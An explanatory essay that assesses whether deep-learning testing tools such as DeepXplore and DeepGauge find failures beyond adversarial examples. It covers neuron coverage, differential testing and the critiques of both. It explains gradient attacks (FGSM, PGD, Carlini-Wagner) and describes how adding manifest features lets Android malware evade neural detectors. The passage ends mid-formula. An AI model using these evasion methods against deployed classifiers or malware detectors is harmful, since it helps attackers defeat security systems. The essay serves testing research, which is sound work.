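# Whether deep-learning testing tools found anything beyond adversarial examples

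## What the testers set out to find and what was already known

Deep-learning testing tools are programs that search automatically for inputs on which a neural network gives a wrong answer. Software engineers have been building them since *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) applied two practices from ordinary software testing to neural networks. It measured how much of a network the tests exercised, and it ran the same input through several networks to see whether they agreed. The tools find thousands of failures. Critics say that most of these are adversarial examples, a weakness that machine-learning researchers described in 2013, and that the new measurements contributed little to finding them.

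### Image classifiers and adversarial examples

Most of the dispute concerns image classifiers. An image classifier is a function f that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "car" or "face". Developers train it on pictures with known labels instead of writing its rules by hand. They adjust its internal numbers, called weights, until its answers match the labels. It can then label pictures from outside the training set. The classifier is a network made of layers of neurons, small units that each compute one number from the outputs of the previous layer. The last layer computes a confidence for every label, and the classifier returns the label with the highest confidence.

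Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that they could change such an answer almost at will by altering the picture so slightly that a person sees no difference. They named the altered pictures adversarial examples. If x is a picture with the correct label y, and f labels it correctly, then an adversarial example is a picture x + p for which

$$f(x+p) \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad \|p\| \leq \varepsilon .$$

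Here p is a list of changes, one for each pixel value, and the norm ‖p‖ measures how large the changes are. Researchers mostly use either the Euclidean length of p or the maximum norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. The limit ε is small enough that the picture still shows the same thing. The idea has hardly changed since. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still describes a natural-looking input at a very small distance from a real one.

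Szegedy and colleagues found these pictures by picking a wrong label and having an optimiser look for the smallest change that would produce it. This worked for every picture they tried on every network they studied. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits measuring 28 by 28 pixels, changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1) reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the network still got 51% of them right. Random sampling therefore rarely finds the failures that a deliberate search finds easily.

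In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed that many small changes to an input can add up to a large change in a classifier's output. For example, a toy classifier for pictures of 1,000 pixels might give each pixel a weight of either +0.1 or −0.1, multiply every pixel by its weight, add up the results and answer "cat" if the total is above zero. If a photograph of a cat scores 0.5, lowering every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.01 and raising every pixel that has a negative weight by 0.01 reduces the total by 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 1, to −0.5. The classifier no longer answers "cat", though each change moved the total by only 0.001. If the signs of the changes were random, they would mostly cancel out and the total would typically move by about 0.03. In general, changing each of n pixels by ε in the direction that lowers the score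 shifts the total by εmn, where m is the average size of the weights. The shift therefore grows with the number of pixels while the largest single change stays at ε.

A deep network has no single list of weights to read the signs from. Its error does, however, have a derivative with respect to every pixel, and the sign of that derivative gives the direction in which a change to the pixel makes the error worse. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore set

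$$p = \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big),$$

where J is the error that training tries to reduce and θ stands for the network's weights. This takes one cheap computation per picture. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, a change after which people can still read the digits, one network misclassified 89.4% of the results, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Methods that follow the derivative in this way are gradient attacks. The standard one today is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which takes many small steps and pulls the picture back inside the ε limit whenever a step leaves it.

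### What the testers wanted instead

Pei and colleagues started from two accidents in which nobody had tampered with the cars' input images. A Google self-driving car had hit a bus under a rare set of conditions, and a Tesla on autopilot had driven into a trailer whose white side was set against a bright sky. According to Pei and colleagues, the companies' test sets contained no such situations, which software engineers call corner cases.

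The testers knew the work on adversarial examples and gave two reasons for going beyond it. First, an attacker has to keep the changes to a picture tiny, or else a person must check whether its label is still correct. Second, they found that adversarial pictures exercised only 52.3% of a network's logic. They compared the problem to a bug that appears only when a program's input is one particular number out of billions, which random tests will almost never find. Similarly, a network that tells cars from faces might get a clown wrong. Few test photographs show a red nose, so tests would miss a mistake that happens only when the neurons for "red" and "nose" are active together.

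The engineers made a testable claim that their tools would produce something different in kind from adversarial examples. The tools would make visible, realistic changes, such as different lighting or dirt on a lens, that reach parts of the network other tests do not reach.

### The oracle problem and three ways round it

Anyone who generates a new test input needs to know the correct output for it. A procedure that distinguishes correct behaviour from incorrect is called a test oracle, and the difficulty of getting one is called the oracle problem. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues trace the term "test oracle" to William Howden in 1978. Without an automatic oracle, a person has to check the outputs. Image classifiers are a difficult case because, as Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2021) point out in *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural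 Networks*, developers who had a procedure that gave the right label for any picture would have no reason to train a network.

One way around the problem is to change a seed, an original picture whose label is known, only slightly and assume that the new picture has the same label. Gradient attacks do this by limiting the change to a small ε, which also makes it hard to see. Dunn and colleagues point out that tests within ε of a seed can expose only one kind of fault, a failure to ignore changes of that size. Such tests can't check whether a model recognises the same car in another position or colour.

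Differential testing looks for errors without using known labels. The tester runs the same input through several systems built for the same job and treats disagreement as a sign of error. If one driving network steers left where two others steer right, at least one is probably mistaken. Engineers had long used this method on C compilers and other traditional software. It misses any mistake that all the systems share, but Pei and colleagues considered such mistakes unlikely because developers mostly build and train their networks independently.

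The 2013 experiments complicate this, because Szegedy and colleagues also tested adversarial examples made for one network on other networks. Examples made for a network with two layers of 200 neurons misled a similar network with layers of 100 neurons 20.3% of the time. Comparing those two networks could miss these shared mistakes, but it would reveal the other four-fifths or so, which only the larger network gets wrong. Ordinary adversarial examples can therefore make two networks disagree, so disagreement alone doesn't show that a tool has found a new kind of failure.

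Metamorphic testing runs a program on related inputs and checks whether the outputs are related as they should be. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposed it for programs whose outputs are hard to check directly, such as one that finds the shortest route through a road network. It is hard to confirm that a route across a large map is the shortest, but if every road runs both ways, the shortest distance must be the same in both directions. The tester can therefore swap the start and finish and run the program again. If the two distances differ, the program has a bug, even if nobody knows the true distance. *Machine Learning Testing* (2019), a survey, gives the example of a program that computes sines, which should return the same value for x and π − x.

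For a photograph, the metamorphic relation might be that a slightly darker copy should get the same label. The logic is the same as for the relation that a two-way road is equally long in both directions, but the photograph relation is less certain because it isn't guaranteed by mathematics. Whether a darkened photograph still shows a recognisable car depends on how dark it is, and only people can judge that. A change is label-preserving if, according to people, the correct label for the original picture is still correct for the changed one. The rule behind adversarial examples, f(x + p) = f(x) for small p, is also a metamorphic relation. A gradient attack differs from a metamorphic test with fog or shadows in the changes the tester allows.

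### Neuron coverage

Programmers often judge a set of tests by code coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run. This measure is useless for a neural network, because the weights determine its behaviour. Pei and colleagues found that ten random inputs ran every line of the code for each network they tested, but activated at most 34% of the neurons. They proposed neuron coverage instead, which is the share of a network's neurons whose output rises above a set threshold for at least one input in the test set.

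Here is a network of five neurons with two test inputs and a threshold of 0.5:

| | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C | Neuron D | Neuron E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Input 2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Input 1 activates A and B, and input 2 activates A and C. Together they cover three of the five neurons, or 60%. If the threshold were 0.25, neuron E would also count and coverage would be 80%, so a coverage figure can't be interpreted without its threshold.

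The formula in *DeepXplore* does not match this definition. As printed, it reads

$$NCov(T, x) = \frac{|\{n \mid \forall x \in T,\ out(n,x) > t\}|}{|N|},$$

where N is the set of neurons, T the set of test inputs and t the threshold. The sign ∀ means "for all", so only neuron A would count and coverage in the example would be 20%. A third input that activated nothing would bring it down to zero. That cannot be the intention: as Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, insist, a coverage measure must never fall when someone adds a test. Elsewhere in their text Pei and colleagues write "for at least one input", and their algorithm keeps a running record of the neurons activated so far, so the slip is one of notation. It has had a long life all the same. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure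 for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, reprinted the formula with the same sign, while Gao (2018), in *Summary on DeepXplore*, wrote it with ∃, "there exists", which is correct.

Coverage-guided testing uses the measure to search for new tests. The tool picks a neuron that no test has activated yet, D in the example, and changes an input until D rises above the threshold. The hope is that an inactive neuron stands for an untested rule. Pei and colleagues based this on research suggesting that each neuron tends to detect its own feature. Gao called that premise "questionable", and the 2013 paper that introduced adversarial examples had already reported that random combinations of neurons in the higher layers were just as meaningful as single neurons. If that holds generally, counting individual neurons is a rather arbitrary way to measure what a network has learned. Researchers have since proposed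 more than ten other criteria, including some that divide each neuron's range into sections or compare its outputs with those on the training data.

### The criticism and what depends on it

Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) make the most direct criticism in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*. They found that however finely a coverage criterion divides up a network's behaviour, adversarial examples appear throughout the divisions and natural pictures in very few of them. They concluded, from evidence they called preliminary, that the failures credited to high coverage more likely came from a search built to find adversarial inputs. The field's terminology also blurs the difference between finding defects and finding adversarial examples. Harel-Canada and colleagues, though sceptical of coverage themselves, measure "defect detection" by how often an adversarial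 attack succeeds.

The answer matters to anyone who accepts such tests as evidence of safety. Suppose a carmaker reports that its tests reached 95% neuron coverage and that its engineers fixed all 2,000 failures they found. If those failures were adversarial examples, the report bears on what an attacker with control over the pixels could do, but not on whether the car would recognize a white trailer under a bright sky. The coverage figure may not help much either. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) raises the possibility that a test set scores high because it shares the biases of the training set. The 2019 version of *DeepXplore* acknowledges that the tool tries only a small subset of possible changes and cannot guarantee the absence of errors.

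Whether a tool found anything beyond adversarial examples depends on the answers to four questions, and a tool can do well on one but badly on another.

1. Does the input lie outside the small-perturbation set, that is, the pictures x + p with ‖p‖ ≤ ε? What counts as small depends on the material. Goodfellow and colleagues used 0.007 for a photograph and 0.25 for digits. Darkening a whole photograph by a fifth takes it far outside the usual limits for photographs, even though a person has no trouble recognising what it shows.

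2. Do people agree that the output is wrong? They can do so only for a valid input, one that they recognise as belonging to the task. Two networks may disagree about a smear that nobody could name, and then there is no right answer for either of them to miss.

3. Had machine-learning research already shown the failure? For small perturbations the answer is yes, from 2013 on. Natural corruptions, meaning changes that no attacker chose, such as blur, noise, fog or poor light, have benchmarks of their own. A tool that makes a network fail in fog has left the small-perturbation set without necessarily discovering anything.

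4. Did coverage or disagreement do the finding? A tool combines seeds, a list of permitted changes, a method of search and some form of guidance. To credit the guidance, someone has to run the same search without it and find fewer failures, or less varied ones. Otherwise the failures may be real, and even new, and still owe nothing to the neurons that the tool was counting.

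## DeepXplore: disagreement between networks as a sign of error

DeepXplore requires at least two networks trained for the same task and a set of seed inputs, which can be unlabelled. The tool starts from a seed on which all the networks agree and changes it until one network's answer differs from the others'. Pei and colleagues count each input that produces such a disagreement as an erroneous behaviour. The same search also aims to raise neuron coverage.

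### The search

Suppose every network answers "car" for a photograph x. The tool picks one network at random, network j, and looks for a changed photograph that gives a high value of

$$\sum_{k \neq j} F_k(x)[c] \;-\; \lambda_1 F_j(x)[c] \;+\; \lambda_2 f_n(x).$$

Here c is the class on which the networks agreed, F_k(x)[c] is network k's confidence in that class, and f_n(x) is the output of a neuron n that no test has activated. The expression grows when the other networks' confidence in "car" stays high, network j's confidence falls, and the neuron's output rises. The tester sets the weights λ₁ and λ₂.

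If three networks have confidences in "car" of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, the tool has picked the third network, and λ₁ = 1, the first two parts add up to 0.90 + 0.85 − 0.80 = 0.95. If a darker copy of the photograph changes the confidences to 0.88, 0.84 and 0.30, that sum rises to 1.42. Pei and colleagues set λ₂ to 0.1 in their main experiments on images, so a neuron with an output of 0.5 would add only 0.05.

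The tool raises the expression by gradient ascent:

1. It computes the derivative of the whole expression with respect to every pixel.
2. It adjusts that derivative so that the step will be a permitted change, such as a change in brightness.
3. It multiplies the result by a step size s and adds it to the picture.
4. It runs all the networks again. If network j now disagrees with the rest, the tool saves the picture, records which neurons it activated and moves on to the next seed. Otherwise it picks another inactive neuron and takes another step.

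The middle term is an adversarial attack on network j. Developers usually train classifiers to reduce the error J = −log F_j(x)[c], where c is the correct label. Its derivative is

$$\nabla_x J = -\,\frac{\nabla_x F_j(x)[c]}{F_j(x)[c]} .$$

The confidence in the denominator is always positive, so a gradient step that lowers F_j(x)[c] points in the same direction as one that raises J. Goodfellow and colleagues had used that direction in 2014, keeping only the sign of each component. Without the other two terms and the adjustment in step 2, DeepXplore would be an iterative gradient attack with no ε limit.

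The sum over the other networks does change what the attack finds. It favours inputs that mislead network j but not the others, whereas an attacker would often prefer an input that misleads them all. The tool's makers chose this deliberately. In Foretellix's *DeepXplore and new ideas for verifying ML systems* (2017), a blog post by a verification engineer who corresponded with them, they describe the goal of differential testing as finding behaviours that do not transfer between networks. Because the seed has no label, the other networks in effect supply one.

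### Lighting, boxes and dirt

The clearest departure from earlier attacks is step 2. Pei and colleagues defined three kinds of permitted change for images.

For lighting, the tool must change every pixel by the same amount. It brightens the picture if the average of the pixel derivatives is positive and darkens it if the average is negative. That average is proportional to the derivative of the objective with respect to brightness, so the search still follows a derivative, but it can vary only one number, while an ordinary attack on a 28-by-28 digit can vary 784. This makes lighting changes a much weaker form of attack. For example, if half the pixel weights in the toy cat classifier described earlier were +0.1 and half were −0.1, darkening every pixel equally would not change the score.

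The second change is a single small rectangle that the tool can place anywhere. Pei and colleagues meant it to simulate an attacker blocking part of a camera. But the tool changes each pixel inside the rectangle according to that pixel's own derivative, so this is an ordinary gradient attack limited in area instead of strength. The third change is many tiny patches that can only get darker, to simulate dirt on the lens.

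None of these rules keeps the change small. The published algorithm requires only that pixel values stay within their range and that the change has the right shape, and it loops until the networks disagree. The resulting pictures can therefore lie well outside the small-perturbation set, or inside it, since the search can succeed at the first step. Because the change can be large, the seed's label may no longer apply.

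The makers also chose these changes because, as they told Foretellix, gradients can guide them efficiently, whereas a tool could only try rotations or flips at random. In the 2019 version of their paper, Pei and colleagues name snow and rain as conditions for which derivatives are hard to compute.

### What the tool found

Pei and colleagues tested three networks on each of five datasets, for a total of 15 networks with 132,057 neurons. They gave the tool 2,000 random seeds per network and allowed only lighting changes for the images in this experiment.

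| Dataset | Networks | Disagreements from 2,000 seeds |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | LeNet-1, LeNet-4, LeNet-5 | 1,073; 1,968; 827 |
| ImageNet photographs | VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet50 | 1,969; 1,976; 1,996 |
| Udacity driving frames | three variants of Nvidia's DAVE-2 | 1,720; 1,866; 1,930 |
| PDF files | three malware detectors | 1,103; 789; 1,253 |
| Android apps | three malware detectors | 2,000; 2,000; 2,000 |

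DeepXplore found about 24,500 disagreements in total from 30,000 attempts, taking about a second for each on a laptop. It could brighten or darken nearly every seed photograph until the chosen network disagreed with the others.

DeepXplore's best-known find is a pair of frames from a car's front camera. For the first frame, one of the DAVE-2 networks correctly steers left. For a slightly darker copy, it steers right, towards a guardrail. This is clearly wrong even without a second network for comparison, because the road is the same in both frames. A camera could also plausibly record the darker frame at another time of day, so this is a real failure of the kind the testers set out to find.

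The network received one still frame and returned one steering angle. Pei and colleagues describe the outcome as a crash, although no car was moving, either on a road or in a simulator. A car processes many frames a second, so a single bad angle may or may not matter. Pei and colleagues also agreed with Foretellix that a real self-driving car would have other software to handle the network's mistakes, and that this software should be tested too.

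### Whether disagreement proves an error

Disagreement doesn't tell the tester which network is wrong, and it proves an error only if the input has exactly one correct label.

Pei and colleagues told Foretellix that they ran into the second problem themselves when they also tried starting the search from random inputs instead of real pictures. The tool still produced disagreements, but on images that did not look real. A picture that shows nothing has no correct class, so no network can be wrong about it. Starting from a real photograph makes a meaningful picture much more likely, but if the search can keep darkening the photograph until the networks disagree, the result may also show nothing. Later researchers checked the tool's pictures by eye, which the tool was meant to spare testers from doing.

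Another DeepXplore experiment shows that two networks need to differ only slightly for the tool to find a disagreement. It compared a small digit-recognition network, LeNet-1, with slightly different versions of it. The tool needed 70 steps on average to find a first disagreement when the second network had one extra filter (a small pattern detector) in each convolutional layer, and 454 when it had trained for five more passes through the same data. The search reached its 1,000-step limit without finding a disagreement only when the networks were identical or their training sets differed by one of 60,000 pictures. Any two different networks place the boundary between "4" and "9" in slightly different places, and the search is built to find pictures that fall between the two boundaries. Some of these are clear fours that one network gets wrong, while others may be digits that people would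 also disagree about.

Steering is harder still, since each network returns an angle and two angles are almost never equal, so the tester has to decide how large a difference counts as disagreement. Foretellix's engineer adds that a driver may be able to pass an obstacle on either side, and that two reliable driving systems may differ on exactly when it is safe to start a turn. In his view, an inconsistency means only that "there could be an error here", and someone has to check the cases by hand.

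Differential testing misses any error that all the networks share. Networks may rarely share a mistake if they are developed independently, but the networks in these experiments were hardly independent. All three driving networks were variants of one Nvidia design, and the team trained them on the same Udacity recordings. The PDF detectors differed only in their number of layers. If the Udacity recordings contain no white trailer under a bright sky, then none of the three driving networks has learned about one, and they may well agree on driving into it, so differential testing is weakest on the accidents that motivated the work. Foretellix's engineer raised the same problem, using tsunamis and driving on the left as examples, and DeepXplore's developers conceded it.

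In one experiment, though, Pei and colleagues knew the real defect in advance. They relabelled 30% of the nines in the MNIST training set, roughly 1,800 pictures, as ones. They trained one LeNet-5 network on the damaged set and another on the clean set. DeepXplore then generated pictures that the clean network labelled 9 and the damaged network labelled 1. By searching the training set for the pictures most similar to the generated pictures, the researchers identified 95.6% of the mislabelled nines.

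A disagreement can lead back to a fault in the training data, which is more than an adversarial example usually reveals. But the test conditions were favorable, because the method needed a second network trained on correct labels, and anyone who has those labels can find the wrong ones by comparing the two lists. The researchers also knew which two digits to look at. DeepXplore reports what share of the wrong labels the method caught, but not how many correct labels it also flagged.

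### The comparison with adversarial examples

Pei and colleagues wrote that adversarial images "can not expose different types of erroneous behaviors", and gave low neuron coverage as the reason. They counted the neurons activated by equal numbers of DeepXplore inputs, adversarial inputs and random test images. On average, DeepXplore's inputs covered 33.2% more neurons than the adversarial inputs and 34.4% more than the test images.

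This comparison favors DeepXplore, because DeepXplore searches for inputs that activate new neurons and the attack does not. It also can't show that the tool finds other types of error. That would require sorting the errors into types, for instance by checking whether a network trained to resist PGD still fails on DeepXplore's pictures. Pei and colleagues did not do this, and instead inferred that the failures were varied because the activated neurons were.

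DeepXplore supports that inference with an experiment on pairs of digits. Two pictures of the same digit had 74 active neurons in common on average, out of about 84 active in each, while pictures of different digits had only 46 in common. This shows that the active neurons depend on what the picture contains, but not that activating a new neuron makes a new error more likely. The results for PDF files suggest that this second link is weak. The ordinary test set for those files already activated 100% of the neurons at a threshold of 0.75, yet DeepXplore still produced between 789 and 1,253 disagreements per network.

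High coverage can also be very easy to reach. The survey *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (Ben Braiek and Khomh, 2018) cites an experiment in which 25 random MNIST pictures brought a digit network close to 100% coverage. Pei and colleagues used a higher threshold and got only 58% to 84% from all 10,000 test pictures.

They did run their own search with and without the coverage term, by setting λ₂ to 1 or to 0. Each of three runs used 2,000 MNIST seeds:

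| Run | Distance from seed, without → with coverage | Neuron coverage | Disagreements found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 237.9 → 283.3 | 69.4% → 70.6% | 871 → 776 |
| 2 | 194.6 → 253.2 | 66.7% → 67.8% | 789 → 680 |
| 3 | 170.8 → 182.7 | 68.9% → 70.2% | 734 → 658 |

The tool found 10% to 14% fewer disagreements when it used the coverage term. Pei and colleagues reasonably answered that the count is a poor measure, since a tester can inflate it by making tiny changes to one bad image. They preferred to measure diversity, which rose in all three runs.

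DeepXplore defines diversity as the distance between each generated picture and its seed, summed over all pixels. This does not measure how much the generated pictures differ from one another or how many separate faults they expose. Because this experiment allowed only lighting changes, a greater distance means a larger change in brightness. The coverage term therefore made the tool brighten or darken the digits more, which a tester could also do by taking larger steps.

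The distances also allow a rough comparison with the older attacks. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a distance of 237.9 over 784 pixels is an average change of 0.30 per pixel, and the other two runs without coverage average 0.25 and 0.22. Goodfellow and colleagues allowed changes of 0.25 on the same digits. On MNIST, DeepXplore's pictures were therefore about as far from their seeds as ordinary adversarial examples, although the change was a uniform shift, which is easier to imagine a camera producing.

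Only one other experiment compared the two kinds of input directly. Pei and colleagues added 100 of DeepXplore's pictures to the training data of the three LeNet networks, labelled them by majority vote among the networks, and trained for five more passes. Average accuracy was 1 to 3 percent higher than after the same training with adversarial or random pictures. But the paper lists these networks at 98.3% to 99.0% accuracy, which leaves room for a gain of at most 1.7 points on the usual test set. Either the networks started lower in this experiment, or part of the lead arose because the other pictures made their networks worse. The experiment used very small networks and only 100 pictures, and nobody repeated it on the driving networks, where errors would matter more in practice.

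### The missing control

Pei and colleagues compared DeepXplore's inputs with unchanged test pictures and with adversarial ones, but not with the same photographs brightened or darkened by random amounts of the same size as DeepXplore's changes. Without that control, the count of 1,969 to 1,996 errors on photographs might reflect a clever search or networks that handle unusual lighting badly.

The same team nearly answered this question two months after DeepXplore's publication. *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) presented a tool called VeriVis. Pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, so there are only 200 ways to shift the brightness by up to 100 in either direction, and VeriVis tries all of them instead of searching. It counts a violation when the shift changes a network's top answer or, for steering, moves the output by more than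 0.1.

| Network | Shifts out of 200 that caused a violation |
|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 39.4 |
| VGG-19 | 42.3 |
| ResNet50 | 43.0 |
| DAVE-2, original | 35.6 |
| DAVE-2, changed initialisation | 79.0 |
| DAVE-2, with dropout | 56.1 |

These are averages over ten pictures, for the same six network designs that DeepXplore tested. On the three photograph classifiers, a brightness shift picked at random from this range would change the answer about one time in five. If all photographs were equally sensitive, ten random attempts on each would change the answer at least once for 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, of them. But some photographs are surely more robust than others, a shift of 100 is large, and a changed answer is not quite the same as a disagreement with two other networks. Even so, much of DeepXplore's success with lighting doesn't seem to depend on the derivative or the neurons.

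Pei and colleagues also compared a gradient search for brightness, of the kind DeepXplore uses, with the full sweep of brightness levels, and the sweep found up to 64.8 times as many violations. This figure overstates the sweep's advantage, because the sweep counts every brightness level that causes a violation in a picture, while a gradient search tests only the levels on its path. But the violations followed no obvious pattern across brightness levels, so the gradient at one level would be a poor guide to the next. The sweep took five seconds per picture on VGG-19.

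VeriVis also found brightness failures in five commercial image services, including those of Google, Microsoft and Amazon, without access to their neurons or derivatives. This supports the testers on another point, that sensitivity to lighting was a real and widespread weakness in 2017, whatever the best way to find it.

### The malware tests

DeepXplore's only perfect score came on Android apps, where it succeeded with all 2,000 seeds on all three networks. This result can be compared unusually directly with earlier attacks, because Pei and colleagues took the three networks' designs from a paper about adversarial examples.

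Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*, trained detectors on DREBIN, a collection of 129,013 apps, of which 5,560 are malicious. DREBIN describes each app with 545,333 yes-or-no features, such as whether it requests access to the camera. The attack computes the derivative of the network's output with respect to every feature, adds the missing feature that does most to make the app look harmless, and repeats. To keep the malware working, it never removes features and adds only those that correspond to an extra line in the app's manifest, the file that declares the app's components and permissions. It can add at most 20 features.

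DeepXplore followed the same rules for Android, allowing only the addition of features to the manifest. The accuracies that Pei and colleagues quote show which versions of the earlier networks they meant. Because the weights were not available, they trained their own copies.

| Neurons in the two hidden layers | Malware that Grosse and colleagues got past the network | Features added on average | DeepXplore |
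|---|---|---|---|
| 200 and 200 | 78.28% | 11.0 | 2,000 of 2,000 |
| 50 and 50 | 60.02% | 14.7 | 2,000 of 2,000 |
| 200 and 10 | 36.62% | 17.5 | 2,000 of 2,000 |

DeepXplore's higher success rate may reflect an easier task rather than a better search. Pei and colleagues mention no 20-feature limit, and a search that can keep adding features has more chances to succeed. The earlier attack also had to make malware look harmless, while DeepXplore only needs one network to label an app differently from the others, whether as malware or as harmless. In the paper's two printed examples, malware is classified as harmless after DeepXplore adds entries such as a Bluetooth feature or permission to make phone calls.

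These are adversarial examples in the full sense, because an optimiser chose the additions and no honest developer would declare a list of unused components that happens to mislead a detector. They matter because malware authors do try to evade detectors, but Grosse and colleagues had already demonstrated the weakness in June 2016. Pei and colleagues also drew on earlier work for the PDF tests, taking the rules for what may change in a file from a 2014 study by Nedim Šrndic and Pavel Laskov on evading a PDF malware detector.

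Researchers can run an altered malware app to check whether its label is still correct. *HashTran-DNN* (2018), a later study of attacks on Android detectors, did this for 496 altered samples per attack, rebuilding each app and monitoring it in an emulator. Pei and colleagues instead relied on the argument that adding lines to an app's manifest doesn't change its code.

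## Experiments on whether neuron coverage adds anything to an attack

DeepXplore found fewer disagreements when its search also aimed to raise neuron coverage, but Pei and colleagues ran that comparison only on digits. Other researchers have since tested coverage on more networks, with more criteria and against standard attacks, and their results are mostly unfavourable. Nearly all of these studies count adversarial examples as the defects, so they provide little evidence about other kinds of failure.

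### Adversarial examples as bugs

*Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) adapts a rule from aviation software, where tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself, into coverage criteria for neural networks. Under the strictest criterion, two test inputs cover a pair of neurons in adjacent layers if the first neuron switches on or off while the rest of its layer stays as it was, and the neuron in the next layer switches too. The paper judges the criteria partly by the bugs they helped to find, and states that "Bugs here refer to adversarial examples."

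Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, relied on the same assumption when they proposed a set of finer criteria. They ran the training data through a network, recorded the lowest and highest output of every neuron, and measured tests against that range:

- k-multisection coverage divides each neuron's range into k equal sections and gives the share of sections that the tests reach.
- Neuron boundary coverage gives the share of range limits, upper and lower, that the tests exceed. Strong neuron activation coverage looks only at the upper limits.
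- Top-k neuron coverage gives the share of neurons that are among the k most active in their layer for at least one test. A related measure counts the different patterns that these most active neurons form.

With the earlier notation, and with Sᵢⁿ for the i-th section of neuron n's range, k-multisection coverage is

$$\mathrm{KMNC}(T,k)=\frac{1}{k\,|N|}\sum_{n\in N}\big|\{\,i \mid \exists x\in T:\ out(n,x)\in S_i^n\,\}\big| .$$

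If a neuron's range is 0 to 1 and k is 10, three tests with outputs of 0.12, 0.17 and 0.85 cover two of its ten sections. The boundary criteria rest on the idea that neuron states that ordinary inputs rarely produce are more likely to go with errors on unfamiliar inputs. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, still describes this as the core insight behind such tests.

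To validate the criteria, Ma and colleagues measured coverage on the 10,000 MNIST test images, then measured it again after adding 10,000 adversarial examples from a standard attack. On LeNet-4, adding examples from one attack raised k-multisection coverage (with k = 10,000) from 39.7% to 52.3% and boundary coverage from 9.1% to 16.2%. They concluded that higher coverage may indicate a higher chance of detecting defects.

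Adding pictures can raise these measures but never lower them, and this experiment doubled the number of pictures. Ma and colleagues did not add 10,000 more ordinary digits, or noisy ones, for comparison. That comparison matters because their count of patterns was in effect a count of pictures. On the photograph classifier ResNet-50, 5,000 ordinary photographs produced 4,999 patterns, and adding 5,000 adversarial ones brought the total to as many as 9,998. Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, later found that this count grows almost as fast with ordinary pictures as with adversarial ones.

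DeepGauge's results also include failures that the boundary criteria miss. The Carlini-Wagner attack uses an optimiser to look for a very small change to a picture that produces a wrong answer. Adding 10,000 of these altered pictures did not change strong neuron activation coverage, the share of neurons pushed above their usual range, which stayed at 13.5% on LeNet-4 and 14.9% on LeNet-5. A network can evidently fail without any more of its neurons exceeding that range.

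Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, ran the missing control on language models, including BERT and GPT-2. They compared the coverage added by erroneous inputs with the coverage added by merely noisy ones. The difference was 0.32%, so nearly all of the gain came from the inputs being new.

Counting adversarial examples as bugs is also circular, because the engineers had promised to find failures of a different kind. If a study counts only adversarial examples, a coverage tool can at best equal an attack, and anything else it finds is ignored. The critics' experiments have the same limitation when they use the same count. Kim and colleagues observe that coverage researchers have tested their methods little or not at all on other faults, including ordinary pictures that a network gets wrong. They think this is largely because adversarial examples became known first.

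### Why one test per region proves little

Li, Ma and colleagues followed up their original criticism with *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (2019), which gives two reasons why coverage helps in ordinary software. First, inputs that run the same part of a program tend to fail or succeed together. If a branch always divides by zero, any test that enters it exposes the bug, and a second test of that branch adds nothing. Second, aiming for high coverage leads testers to exercise rarely used parts of the program, which may contain rare bugs.

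Li and colleagues found adversarial examples throughout the regions that coverage criteria define, so a region that contains a correctly labelled picture will usually contain wrongly labelled ones too. If a neural network labels one picture correctly, that gives no assurance that it will label the others in the same region correctly.

Finer regions don't solve this, because there soon aren't enough natural pictures to fill them. LeNet-4 has 148 neurons. If a criterion classed each neuron only as "high" or "low" and counted every combination across the network, there would be 2¹⁴⁸ combinations, or about 4 × 10⁴⁴, and the MNIST test set could reach at most 10,000 of them. A tool that targets an empty region is therefore unlikely to find a natural picture there. If the tool also follows the gradient of the network's error, it will probably find an adversarial example whichever region it targets.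 This fits Li and colleagues' view that earlier finds came from the search, not the coverage.

If neuron coverage adds nothing to an attack, the attack should work just as well without increasing coverage. Yan and colleagues tested this by modifying a gradient attack to limit the change in coverage while it searched for a wrong answer. The attack still succeeded almost 100% of the time on all their networks. This is strong evidence that adversarial failures do not depend on new coverage, though it leaves open whether rare natural failures do.

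Li and colleagues did find a use for neuron outputs in estimating how accurate a network would be on a particular set of data, such as a hospital's own scans, when experts could label only a few examples. They used the outputs of the last hidden layer to choose a representative sample, and needed about half as many labels as random sampling for the same precision. Their method estimates a failure rate rather than searching for individual failures.

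### A coverage term inside an attack

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the effect of coverage most directly, by adding it to two standard attacks, PGD and Carlini-Wagner. Their version of the Carlini-Wagner attack looks for a change p that minimises

$$c\,L(x+p,\,y)\;+\;\|p\|\;+\;\lambda\sum_{l} D\big(out_l(x+p),\,U\big).$$

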